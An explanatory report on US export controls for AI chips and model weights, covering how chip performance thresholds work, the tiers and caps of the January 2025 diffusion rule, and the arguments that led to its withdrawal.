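# Graded access to AI chips and models as an alternative to outright denial

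## Chips, computing power and the two ways of restricting them

Export controls on AI chips let a government decide who abroad may buy the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The United States introduced its first such controls in October 2022, against China, and has rewritten them several times since. There are two broad approaches. Outright denial bars a country from obtaining any controlled AI chips. Graded access gives countries or buyers something short of free purchase, such as a weaker chip, a capped number of good ones, or rented time on chips that stay in someone else's data centre. Supporters of the two approaches disagree about money, alliances, military risk and how the restricted country will react. In particular, they disagree about whether partial access would leave a state such as China less inclined to race for advanced AI than outright denial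 does.

### What the chips do

The core of a modern AI model is its weights, a very long list of learned numbers. In training, a developer feeds text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The developer then runs the trained model on users' queries, which engineers call inference. Both stages consist mostly of multiplying matrices. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for games and 3D images, suit AI better than ordinary processors because they do huge numbers of these multiplications in parallel (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). The computing power they supply is usually called "compute".

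Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every six months since 2010. Running finished models, known as inference, also takes a lot of compute. One copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service needs thousands, and Google estimated that inference took 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use between 2019 and 2021. A limit on chips therefore restricts both which models a country can build and how widely it can use them.

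Better algorithms weaken limits on chips over time. Egan (2025) estimates in *Global Compute and National Security* that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves every eight months, falling to about an eighth after two years. Egan thinks chips still decide who leads because the most advanced models keep needing more compute. But a rival with a fixed stock of chips needs less compute each year to reach the previous year's level of ability, and chip controls can delay the rival from reaching that level but not prevent it.

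### Why governments control chips rather than software

An AI developer also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, which are all harder for governments to withhold. Anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that can do only a finite amount of work, and whoever holds it can stop others from using it by unplugging it. Chips also have published specifications, so officials can count them and add up their computing power. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

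Someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, though nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. An inspector who finds a data centre still can't tell which models it is training, or whether it is doing AI work at all, unless the owner monitors and reports its use. This is a problem for any bargain that lets a country keep its chips only if it uses them in agreed ways.

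Withholding chips also works because so few firms make them. The American company Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs in the early 2020s. Nvidia designs its chips but relies on other firms to manufacture them, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced production, and Samsung had the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the best GPU from AMD, Nvidia's American rival, slightly overtook Nvidia's best in 16-bit speed in 2025. They doubt that this threatens Nvidia much, partly because so many developers depend on Nvidia's software.

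### How a US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the system, more through licences than flat bans. An exporter first classifies the product (advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090) and then checks whether sending it to the destination requires a licence. If it does, the exporter must apply for one unless a licence exception covers the sale. BIS reviews applications under a published policy. Under a presumption of approval, the exporter can expect approval unless there is a problem. Case-by-case review leaves the outcome open. A presumption of denial is close to a ban, though BIS can still approve the application. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control considerably by changing the review policy, without changing the list of products.

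BIS sorts destinations into groups. The most important group for AI chips is D:5, which BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* labels "U.S. Arms Embargoed Countries" and draws from the State Department's embargo list. It includes China, Russia and North Korea. The controls also apply outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rules, a chip made in Taiwan can need a US licence if its maker relied on certain US technology or software. Without these rules, a control on Nvidia's products would not cover exports from Taiwan, where most of them are made.

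### Measuring a chip

To draw a line between chips, BIS needs a number. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiply-accumulate steps: multiply two numbers, then add a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts each such step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. An Nvidia H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already counts every step twice, so MacTOPS is about 495, and the sum is

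2 × 495 × 16 = 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold is 4,800, and the H100 scores more than three times that. A chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores exactly 4,800. So does one that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so a maker gains nothing by advertising speed at a shorter bit length. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must also ignore the faster speeds that datasheets quote for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip work because many entries are zero.

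TPP measures a single chip, so a buyer could get around a TPP limit by ordering a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced silicon in square millimetres. A small chip built with the same technology as a big one has a lower TPP but about the same density. The strictest density threshold is 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 1,600, a third of the main TPP threshold, reaches it if its advanced silicon measures about 270 square millimetres or less.

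Neither number includes memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the size and speed of a chip's memory matter a great deal in AI work, and a chip with a low TPP score may perform better in practice than the score suggests.

### The lines of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created the first licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to China. BIS said China was using such computing to design weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. The same rule restricted the machines needed to make advanced chips, to keep China from producing its own. It made one exception for chipmaking items, allowing case-by-case review if the user in China was headquartered in the United States or a friendly country.

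The 2022 controls covered a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data-transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second, so a powerful chip with a lower transfer rate was exempt. Nvidia promptly sold China the A800 and H800, which were essentially its A100 and H100 with slower connections to other chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly built its models on a few thousand H800s, using clever engineering to make up for the slow links.

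A year later BIS dropped the data-transfer condition, which caught both chips, and set up what it called a "tiered approach". For chips sold for data centres it worked like this:

| Grade of chip | To China and the rest of D:5 | To other listed countries |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more; or 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of approval |
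| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92; or 1,600 or more with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Licence exception, after notice to BIS and a 25-day review | Licence exception, no notice |
| Below both bands | No licence under this entry | No licence under this entry |

The exception did not cover military buyers, and BIS could refuse it after the review. The "other listed countries", including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, were those that raised national-security or missile concerns and were not close partners. BIS included them because Chinese companies were buying chips through third countries and foreign subsidiaries. For the same reason, a company headquartered in a D:5 country faced the presumption of denial wherever it took delivery.

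So even the policy that people describe as cutting China off, on paper, denied only the top grade of chips, required advance notice for the next grade, and allowed open sale below that. How much computing power this leaves a buyer depends on where the thresholds are set and how fast the best chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues compared the TPP of Nvidia's highest-scoring GPU of 2025 with that of the best one it could export. The ratio was 3.54 under the 2022 thresholds and 23.6 under the 2023 thresholds, which the diffusion rule of January 2025 kept while extending licensing to most of the world. It fell back to 3.54 when the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved customers. These ratios compare single chips at their theoretical peak and don't account for smuggling.

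### Four kinds of access

Selling chips is the most complete of several ways to share AI capability. The owner can train and run any model without answering to anyone, and after delivery the seller has little control except through the next order.

The next level of access is renting, in which the customer sends instructions over a network to chips in someone else's data centre. The operator can cut the connection at any moment but cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained and downloaded. For years, the controls largely did not cover renting. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one abroad, as long as the data centre's owner was not Chinese. That changed on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a new licence requirement for data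 centres that supply "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS (2026) presented this as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment.

At a lower level of access, a country may hold a model's weights without having had the compute to train it. It can then run the model on its own chips and adapt it, and the developer cannot control how it does so. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. BIS created an export control in the diffusion rule for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

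The lowest level of access is use of a model through an application programming interface (API), where the customer's software sends a query and the developer's computers send back an answer. The developer keeps the weights and can limit or end the service. However, a customer who collects enough answers can train its own model on them, a technique known as distillation. Egan says this yields a comparable model for a fraction of the original compute.

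The ladder ranks forms of access by how much a recipient can do with them. Ranking them by how much a supplier can take back would give a different order. Model weights are below rented chips on the ladder, but they are harder to take back, because a supplier that can end a chip lease has no way to recall a file. Anyone who hopes to use access as leverage over a rival has to care about whether it can be withdrawn at least as much as about what it lets the rival do.

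### Two senses of racing

"Race" covers two kinds of behaviour that a chip policy might affect. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) describes both, mostly in relation to third countries such as the Gulf states. A state can race by spending more and moving faster to build its own chips and models. Critics of tight controls expect denial to cause this, as countries that lose access to American chips pay for an alternative. A state can also race by accepting more safety risk to get ahead, for instance by releasing a system with less testing. Winter-Levy reports the worry that competition between the United States and China already pushes both to cut corners on safety, and that wide exports would make this worse by bringing in more competitors.

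The race to build chips could slow while the race to build AI models speeds up. If China could buy good American chips freely, its companies would have less reason to pay for inferior domestic ones, so the chip race might slacken. But the same purchases would let them train larger models sooner, and if they caught up with their American competitors, both sides might feel more pressure to skip safety work. Denial could have the opposite effect, prompting frantic spending on chip factories while leaving a gap in models so wide that neither side gains much from rushing. Neither outcome is certain, but anyone who argues that graded access "calms the race" needs to specify whether they mean the race in chips or in models.

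The two senses also differ in how easily outsiders can observe them. Spending on chip factories shows up in budgets. Egan cites close to $100 billion through one Chinese state fund, though we can't tell from that figure what China would have spent if American chips had been freely available. Skipped safety tests are much harder for an outsider to see.

The question is whether graded access makes an excluded state less inclined to race, in either sense, than outright denial does. The diffusion rule is the most elaborate scheme of graded access that the United States has written for AI, but it is only indirectly relevant to this question because it graded access for the countries in the middle and kept denial for China.

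## How the January 2025 diffusion rule worked

The Biden administration released the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. "Diffusion" means the spread of AI chips and models around the world. Before the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had mostly tried to keep advanced chips, even in small numbers, away from the armed forces and intelligence services of certain countries. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule's official text, added a second aim of controlling where in the world anyone could gather enough chips to train the most advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but the Trump administration withdrew the rule that month, and BIS never enforced it.

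### A licence for every destination

Under the 2023 controls, an exporter could ship H100s to Poland or Brazil without a licence. The diffusion rule required a licence to export the top grade of chip, as the 2023 thresholds defined it, to any country. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to match, so such a chip made in Taiwan with US technology needed a licence wherever it was going. The list of countries for which the next grade down needed a licence did not change.

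BIS also wrote a set of exceptions, which made the rule less drastic than it sounds. An exporter first had to find out whether one applied, which depended on where the chips were going, how many there were, and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Together, the exceptions and review policies sorted the world into three tiers.

Two of the exceptions applied almost everywhere outside the bottom tier. One covered powerful chips that the maker had not designed or marketed for data centres, such as high-end gaming cards. The other covered private companies that developed, made or warehoused chips, provided the companies did not use the chips to train models and the final customers were outside the bottom tier. BIS added this second exception to avoid disrupting supply chains.

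### The top and bottom tiers

The top tier had 18 members besides the United States. Ten were in the European Union (Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Sweden, Denmark and Finland), and the others were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS chose places whose governments already worked to keep chips from being diverted to other countries, and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests.

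Sales to these 18 were nearly unrestricted, though a White House fact sheet on the rule says that "no restrictions" applied. Buyers did not need a licence, but each had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier, or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The exporter had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's total reached 253 million TPP, or roughly 16,000 H100s at about 15,800 TPP each. Location alone did not qualify a buyer for the exception. For example, a data centre in France with a parent company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) was not eligible.

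The bottom tier was country group D:5, the arms-embargoed states, plus Macau. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), a guide by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists the members, which include China, Russia, Iran, Haiti, Zimbabwe and Cyprus, a member of the European Union. Exporters selling top-grade chips to these countries, or to their companies abroad, faced the same presumption of denial as before.

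The rule also kept the notice procedure for weaker chips, with small changes. BIS now asked how fast the chip's memory was, which TPP leaves out, and how large a cluster the buyer was planning. It expected the extra information to speed up its reviews and let it clear more notices at the first attempt. The rule might therefore have made some sales of lower-grade chips to China slightly easier.

### Caps for the middle tier

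Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and 19 of NATO's 32 members. These countries have little in common politically. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, US officials grouped them together because they thought these countries' governments had not yet adopted controls on chips and computing power like those of the top tier.

For a small order, an exporter could use an exception instead of a licence. It allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year:

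26,900,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 1,700 H100s

BIS counted orders by ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The exporter had to ship the chips directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and notify BIS of shipments of about 200 H100s or more. According to the White House, the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were below the limit, especially those from universities and medical institutions. Orders below the limit did not count towards any national total.

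Above that limit, the exporter needed a licence. BIS would presume approval until the chips it had licensed for that country reached the cap of 790 million TPP, and then switch to a policy of denial.

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

This allowance covered all of 2025 to 2027 and was the same for every country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had as much as Iceland. Chips exported before 2025 did not count, and chips stopped counting if they broke or left the country. Because BIS counted TPP rather than units, a chip twice as powerful as an H100 used up the cap twice as fast. Exporters had to attach a firm purchase order, and licences generally lapsed after one year instead of the usual four. Both rules made it harder to reserve part of the cap for chips that nobody had yet agreed to buy.

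A government could as much as double its cap, to about 100,000 H100s, by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. The White House described these agreements as bringing the country's policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security into line with American ones. When BIS published the regulation, the space for the names of countries that had signed was empty.

### Approved data-centre operators

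Very large buyers could instead use a scheme that BIS had set up in October 2024 to vet data-centre companies in advance, so that they would not need a separate licence for each shipment. The diffusion rule split this scheme into two kinds of "validated end user", universal and national.

Universal status was for companies with headquarters in the United States or the top tier. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier, as long as they gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. In return they had to accept limits on where they put their computing power:

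- A US company had to keep at least 50 percent of its total in the United States.
- Any universal operator could put at most 25 percent outside the United States and the top tier.
- It could put at most 7 percent in any single country outside them.

Gibson Dunn knew of no precedent in the export regulations for a requirement of this kind. A US cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. To use the full 250,000, it would have had to spread them over at least four middle-tier countries. Because the limits were shares of the company's total, expanding abroad meant expanding at home too. For every chip in a given middle-tier country, the company needed about 13 elsewhere. The White House expected the 7 percent limit to amount to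 "hundreds of thousands of chips", and even 200,000 would imply a company total of nearly three million.

National status was open to companies from anywhere outside the bottom tier, including the middle tier's own, but they needed a separate approval for each country. Each approved company had its own cap, which rose over time:

| Quarter | Cap per company in each country (million TPP) | In H100s, about |
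|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These figures are cumulative installed totals. BIS set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought developers would need for the most advanced models. The figure for early 2026 therefore implies that BIS put the leading developers' needs in early 2025 at around 120,000 H100s.

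Chips belonging to approved operators did not count against the country cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) illustrates this with an imaginary "company ABC", whose licensed chips use up its host country's allowance until it is approved as a national operator and gets its own. A country with three national operators could therefore reach 960,000 H100s in 2027, plus whatever American cloud companies installed there. The country cap of 50,000 applied only to larger buyers that had not accepted BIS's security terms, though people often quote it as the total the rule allowed a middle-tier country.

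The regulation, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws and policies as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), set demanding terms for operators. They had to meet FedRAMP High, a US government security standard for cloud services that handle sensitive unclassified data, and keep their servers in rooms without windows. They had to vet their staff, report their chip inventories twice a year, and remove advanced chips and networking equipment made by bottom-tier companies from their supply chains. They also had to make sure nobody used the chips for unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

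A national operator had to give BIS a list of its customers and explain how it would verify that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 5 milliseconds can be no more than 500 kilometres away.

BIS could inspect an operator's records and facilities, and revoke its status if it broke the terms. A national operator could also lose its status if either government ended their agreement. Revocation would have stopped new deliveries, but chips already delivered would have kept working.

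### The control on model weights

The rule also restricted the export of model weights under a new control list entry, 4E091. The entry covered models whose developers keep the weights private and whose training took at least 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. BIS used training compute as a stand-in for a model's ability and left room to switch to a better measure. No existing model had reached the threshold when the rule came out, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025).

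If an H100 averages 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed in training, it does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, the 1,700 chips in the small-order allowance would take nearly five years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. The 50,000 chips in the basic country cap would take about 58 days.

So the country cap alone did not stop a middle-tier company from training a model above the threshold if it bought most of the chips the cap allowed. BIS barred approved operators from training such a model outside the United States and the top tier without permission, or renting out chips for a company from elsewhere to do it. These operators could still fine-tune one, using up to a quarter of the original training compute. For other buyers, BIS could attach conditions to the licence. BIS also relied on frontier models needing more and more chips. It said the caps would let middle-tier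 companies develop "any AI models short of the frontier", and it expected frontier models to need far more than 50,000 chips by 2027.

Egan estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls to about an eighth in two years. At that rate, by January 2027 a developer could match the first models above the threshold with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the control would not apply. To keep controlling models of that ability, BIS would have had to lower the threshold, but Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise it. Raising it makes sense if the goal is to protect the American lead, but BIS also justified the control on the grounds that such models might help someone make a biological weapon, and that danger does not shrink when better models appear.

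Companies headquartered in the top tier could receive the weights without a licence, either within that tier or at their data centres in the middle tier if the sites met the security standards. BIS would presume denial for companies headquartered outside the top tier. It was stricter about weights than about chips because a single leak could be permanent, since a thief can copy the file and send it around the world. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers produced abroad on controlled chips. Gibson Dunn thought this would cover nearly every closed model above the threshold, and doubted that BIS could enforce it.

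Data centres that stored controlled weights also had to limit how fast data could leave. If an outsider could extract a full copy through a connection within six months, the operator had to replace that connection with a narrow, tightly secured interface. For a model with one terabyte of weights, this applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes a second.

Open weights were exempt. Anyone could publish a model of any size, and could fine-tune published models within generous limits. BIS judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks for the time being, partly because the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. The control also did not apply to closed models weaker than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal them. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, objected that the exemption would push middle-tier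 countries towards open models, where China was strong.

The rule added no restrictions on API access, so a company in Brazil or India that could not hold the weights of a leading American model could still query it.

### A 100,000-chip data centre

Suppose that in early 2025 a middle-tier government wants a data centre with 100,000 H100s, or about 1.58 billion TPP. It could not buy that many through small orders, because it would need 59 buyers, each with a different owner. The government has three realistic routes.

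The country could rely on ordinary licences, but the basic cap covers only half the chips it wants. If it signs a security agreement with the United States and receives the full increase, the cap rises to about the number it wants, but the data centre would use up the country's whole allowance through 2027. Every other large buyer in the country would have to become an approved operator or wait.

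A local company could instead apply for national status. It could have up to 60,000 chips in place by the middle of 2025 and all 100,000 by the last quarter, none of which would count against the country's own cap. The government would probably still need an agreement with Washington. The guidelines for operators make this a condition of national status, although another passage says only that the United States "may" seek assurances first.

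The third route is to invite an American cloud company with universal status. To supply 100,000 chips within its 7 percent limit, the company would need about 1.43 million H100s worldwide. A company half that size could supply half the chips, and a second American company or a local operator could supply the rest. This route requires the least work from the host government, but the chips would belong to a foreign company.

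The choice also affects what the data centre can do. Under either operator scheme, it could run models for customers and train smaller ones. But in the middle tier, an approved operator could store controlled weights only at a site that a US or top-tier company owned or ran. A purely local operator might have 100,000 advanced chips and still be unable to host the best closed American models. A government that wanted those models running inside its borders would need an American or allied partner.

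### The authors' case

The White House wanted "the world's AI" to run "on American rails" without moving the technology's most sensitive parts abroad. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Lennart Heim (2025), then a researcher at the think tank RAND, identified three aims that seem to conflict: keeping the United States and its partners in the lead, managing security risks, and letting useful AI spread. He argued that the rule tried to reconcile them by using compute as leverage. Most countries that wanted large AI data centres needed American chips, so the United States could set the terms of supply.

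Officials had already tried this once, with the UAE, which needed licences for advanced chips after the 2023 controls. Its leading AI company, G42, obtained them by selling its stakes in Chinese firms, removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, and partnering with Microsoft. The administration considered the deal a success because it brought an important country closer to the United States and improved G42's security. But the deal took months, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that most of the parties found the process frustrating. The operator schemes were meant to standardise such deals. A foreign company would know in advance what it had to do and how many chips it would get, with caps published three years ahead. However, G42 badly wanted chips and had the money to reorganise itself, so its case is weak evidence of whether less eager buyers would have accepted similar terms.

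The bargain depended on buyers having no other supplier. Officials argued that China could not supply them because it was still importing and smuggling chips to meet its own needs. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres outside China with its own advanced AI chips. Nvidia and Oracle, which opposed the rule, replied that strict terms would drive buyers to Chinese suppliers. The evidence in January 2025 better supported the officials. The Carnegie Endowment agreed that US leverage was substantial but warned that it could weaken once China made advanced chips at scale, which gave the administration a reason to set its terms early.

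The argument for worldwide controls was that adding countries one at a time does not stop smuggling or Chinese purchases through foreign subsidiaries. In a May commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that Washington had restricted sales to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, partly over fears of diversion to China, and that smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. It expected new controls there to push the trade on to India or Latin America. With a worldwide licence requirement, a smuggler has no uncontrolled country to move to. The caps also limit how many chips can build up in a country before anyone has inspected the buyers. Small orders remained a weak point, because a smuggler could still set up a series of apparently unrelated companies, each buying 1,700 chips a year.

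Officials also wanted to keep the most advanced training in places they trusted. BIS held that exporting advanced models, or the means to make them, carries some risk of theft even when the buyer is a reliable company in an allied country, and that the risk may be greatest at the frontier. The rule therefore imposed a one-year lag on national operators and required American companies to keep half their compute in the United States. The White House described the result as "keeping frontier training at home".

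BIS also defended the lag on safety grounds, saying it would give people time to study each generation of models and develop protections before the weights and the largest clusters spread around the world. Winter-Levy reports a worry that wide exports would add competitors and so put more pressure on safety. The lag bears on this worry because it would keep frontier training to a few countries. But the rule did not require the leading American companies to use the extra time for safety work or to slow down.

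The rule's drafters could also say that it placed few demands on most people, since small buyers were exempt and API access stayed open. The Carnegie Endowment thought the rule mainly affected the few countries with the ambition and ability to build major AI data centres. Some Republicans attacked it, but the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead. So did Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser to Trump, who praised its approach in a newspaper article. In comments submitted that April, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's core security aims but urged the government not to write more rules than it could enforce.

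### What changed for China

The rule left China's legal access to chips unchanged. BIS wrote that it was making "no changes to the strict rules" for the bottom tier, and the Carnegie Endowment likewise found "essentially no change from the status quo". The rule would have narrowed China's indirect routes by making smuggling through third countries harder and preventing China from buying the weights of a controlled model.

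The rule would also have restricted renting chips, but only for training the largest models. Top-tier buyers and approved operators had to promise not to rent compute to companies from outside the top tier for training models above the 10^26 threshold. A Chinese company could still have rented chips abroad to train a smaller model or run a finished one. Gibson Dunn describes the rule as an attempt to close the loophole that allowed such rentals, but it would have closed only part of it.

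For China, the diffusion rule was therefore a better-enforced version of outright denial, and the officials who wrote it did not argue that it would make China less inclined to race. The rule also gave China no way to earn better treatment. A middle-tier government could double its cap by signing an agreement, and a middle-tier company could get a larger cap by passing inspections. Neither option was open to China while it remained on the US arms-embargo list, whatever limits or inspections it might have been willing to accept.

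## Why the rule was withdrawn and what replaced it

Opponents of the diffusion rule mostly complained about its treatment of the middle tier, not of China. Companies that made or rented out chips expected to lose customers there, and governments in the middle tier resented being ranked below their neighbours. Some analysts warned that the rule would also steer buyers towards Chinese technology. The Trump administration took up several of these complaints when it dropped the rule in May 2025, but took another 18 months to repeal the text and replace it.

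### Lost sales and paperwork

The most quoted figure came from Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, the American software and cloud company. Shortly before the rule came out, he wrote that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 percent and hand it to the Chinese. That figure is hard to reconcile with the published text. The rule put no limit on sales inside the United States, by far the largest market, and almost none on sales to the 18 top-tier allies. Middle-tier countries could still buy 50,000 H100s each under ordinary licences, in addition to small orders and the much larger allowances for approved operators.

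Chips were also scarce. In early 2025 Nvidia was selling its newest processors about as fast as TSMC could make them, so a chip the caps kept out of Malaysia would probably have gone to a buyer in Texas. Nvidia would have lost revenue only once supply caught up with demand, which might well have happened before the caps expired at the end of 2027.

The rule also affected companies unevenly. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, thought it arguably made exports simpler for trusted countries and for the large American cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The percentage limits on universal operators favoured larger companies. A company with 300,000 H100s worldwide could have put only 21,000 in Malaysia. Oracle had more to lose because it was smaller than those three and had announced plans to spend $6.5 billion in Malaysia.

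In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked the new administration to remove the caps on middle-tier countries but keep the security standards for data centres. He argued that the caps would make customers in places such as Poland and India doubt whether they could rely on American supply and look elsewhere. The published caps gave buyers more certainty than waiting for officials to judge each licence application, but buyers planning for 2030 could not learn from the rule what they would be allowed to have by then.

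Nvidia also objected to the paperwork, calling the rule a "regulatory morass" of more than 200 pages. BIS had exempted small orders and most of the supply chain, so few buyers would have had to deal with most of those pages. But a company that did would have had to trace each customer's ultimate parent, count shipments against annual limits, and check which of several overlapping exceptions applied.

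### Allies in the middle tier

The rule split the European Union across three tiers, with ten members at the top, 16 in the middle and Cyprus at the bottom. On the day the rule was released, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about restrictions on some member states. They argued that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

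The split also conflicted with the EU's single market, in which goods and companies are supposed to move freely. A German company could have bought unlimited H100s for a site in Germany, but a Polish company building next door would have faced the middle-tier limits because its headquarters were in Poland. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Germany could have hosted one with little more than a certificate, while the same project in Poland would have needed either twice the country's basic cap or an operator that BIS had approved.

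American officials could answer that EU or NATO membership does not guarantee that a government prevents diversion, but the middle tier was so broad that it is hard to see it as a judgement about any particular country. SemiAnalysis pointed out that it included both Singapore, which the United States allows to buy F-35 fighter jets, and Yemen, from which attackers had been firing at tankers. CSIS compared the three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket. A government in the middle tier could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington, but the agreement would not have moved it to the top tier.

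Smaller adjustments could have addressed much of this objection. BIS could have treated the EU as a single destination, for example, or split the middle tier in two. The administration could have kept the caps for countries with a smuggling problem and dropped them for the rest, which is fairly close to what it did in November 2026.

### Whether buyers would have turned to China

The most serious objection was that rationing would send middle-tier buyers to Huawei and shrink the American lead that the policy was meant to protect.

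China had few AI chips to export in 2025. In June, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and would deliver most or all of them to companies inside China. Even if Huawei had exported all 200,000, they would have matched the diffusion rule's basic allowance for only four countries, or fewer after adjusting for the chips' weaker performance. In the best-known attempt to export them, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system using 3,000 Huawei chips in May 2025, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day.

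Kessler's estimate is more persuasive because he was speaking for the administration that had just abandoned the rule, but it does not settle the question for later years. Data centres take years to plan, and engineers who learn to write software for one company's chips are slow to switch to another's. A country that expected to hit its cap in 2027 might therefore have started talking to Huawei well before Huawei could deliver. The objection depends on how quickly Chinese production would grow, and critics of the rule in early 2025 had little evidence that it would grow fast enough to matter before the caps expired.

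The objection was stronger for models than for chips, as CSIS had argued about the exemption for open weights. Unlike a chip, an open model can be distributed to every country at once at almost no cost to its maker. A week after the rule came out, DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which could compete with some of the best American models at reasoning problems. A Brazilian ministry that wanted a powerful model on its own servers could have downloaded R1 that day, while the weights control would have kept it from getting the best future American models.

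The rule's defenders could reply that API access to American models remained open, so most users wouldn't have noticed a difference at first. And a country that adopted a Chinese model might still run it on Nvidia chips. The exemption would mainly have affected governments that insisted on hosting a model themselves.

Withdrawing the diffusion rule also removed a worldwide licence requirement that was meant to catch resellers. CSIS noted that every new data centre abroad adds a possible route for diversion, and that cloud companies choose sites for cheap power and financial incentives, not for national security. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that most companies outside China could buy controlled chips without a licence and then pass them on. It judges that the diffusion rule and a second rule from January 2025 together closed most of these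 loopholes. The second rule, which the administration kept, required chip factories to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless a trusted designer or packager vouched that it was not.

### Withdrawn but not repealed

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and would replace it. BIS said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Industry and foreign governments had raised similar objections. On the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking US export controls.

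Because BIS withdrew the rule before it operated, nobody can say from experience whether middle-tier buyers would have accepted its terms or gone elsewhere. Both sides were arguing from forecasts.

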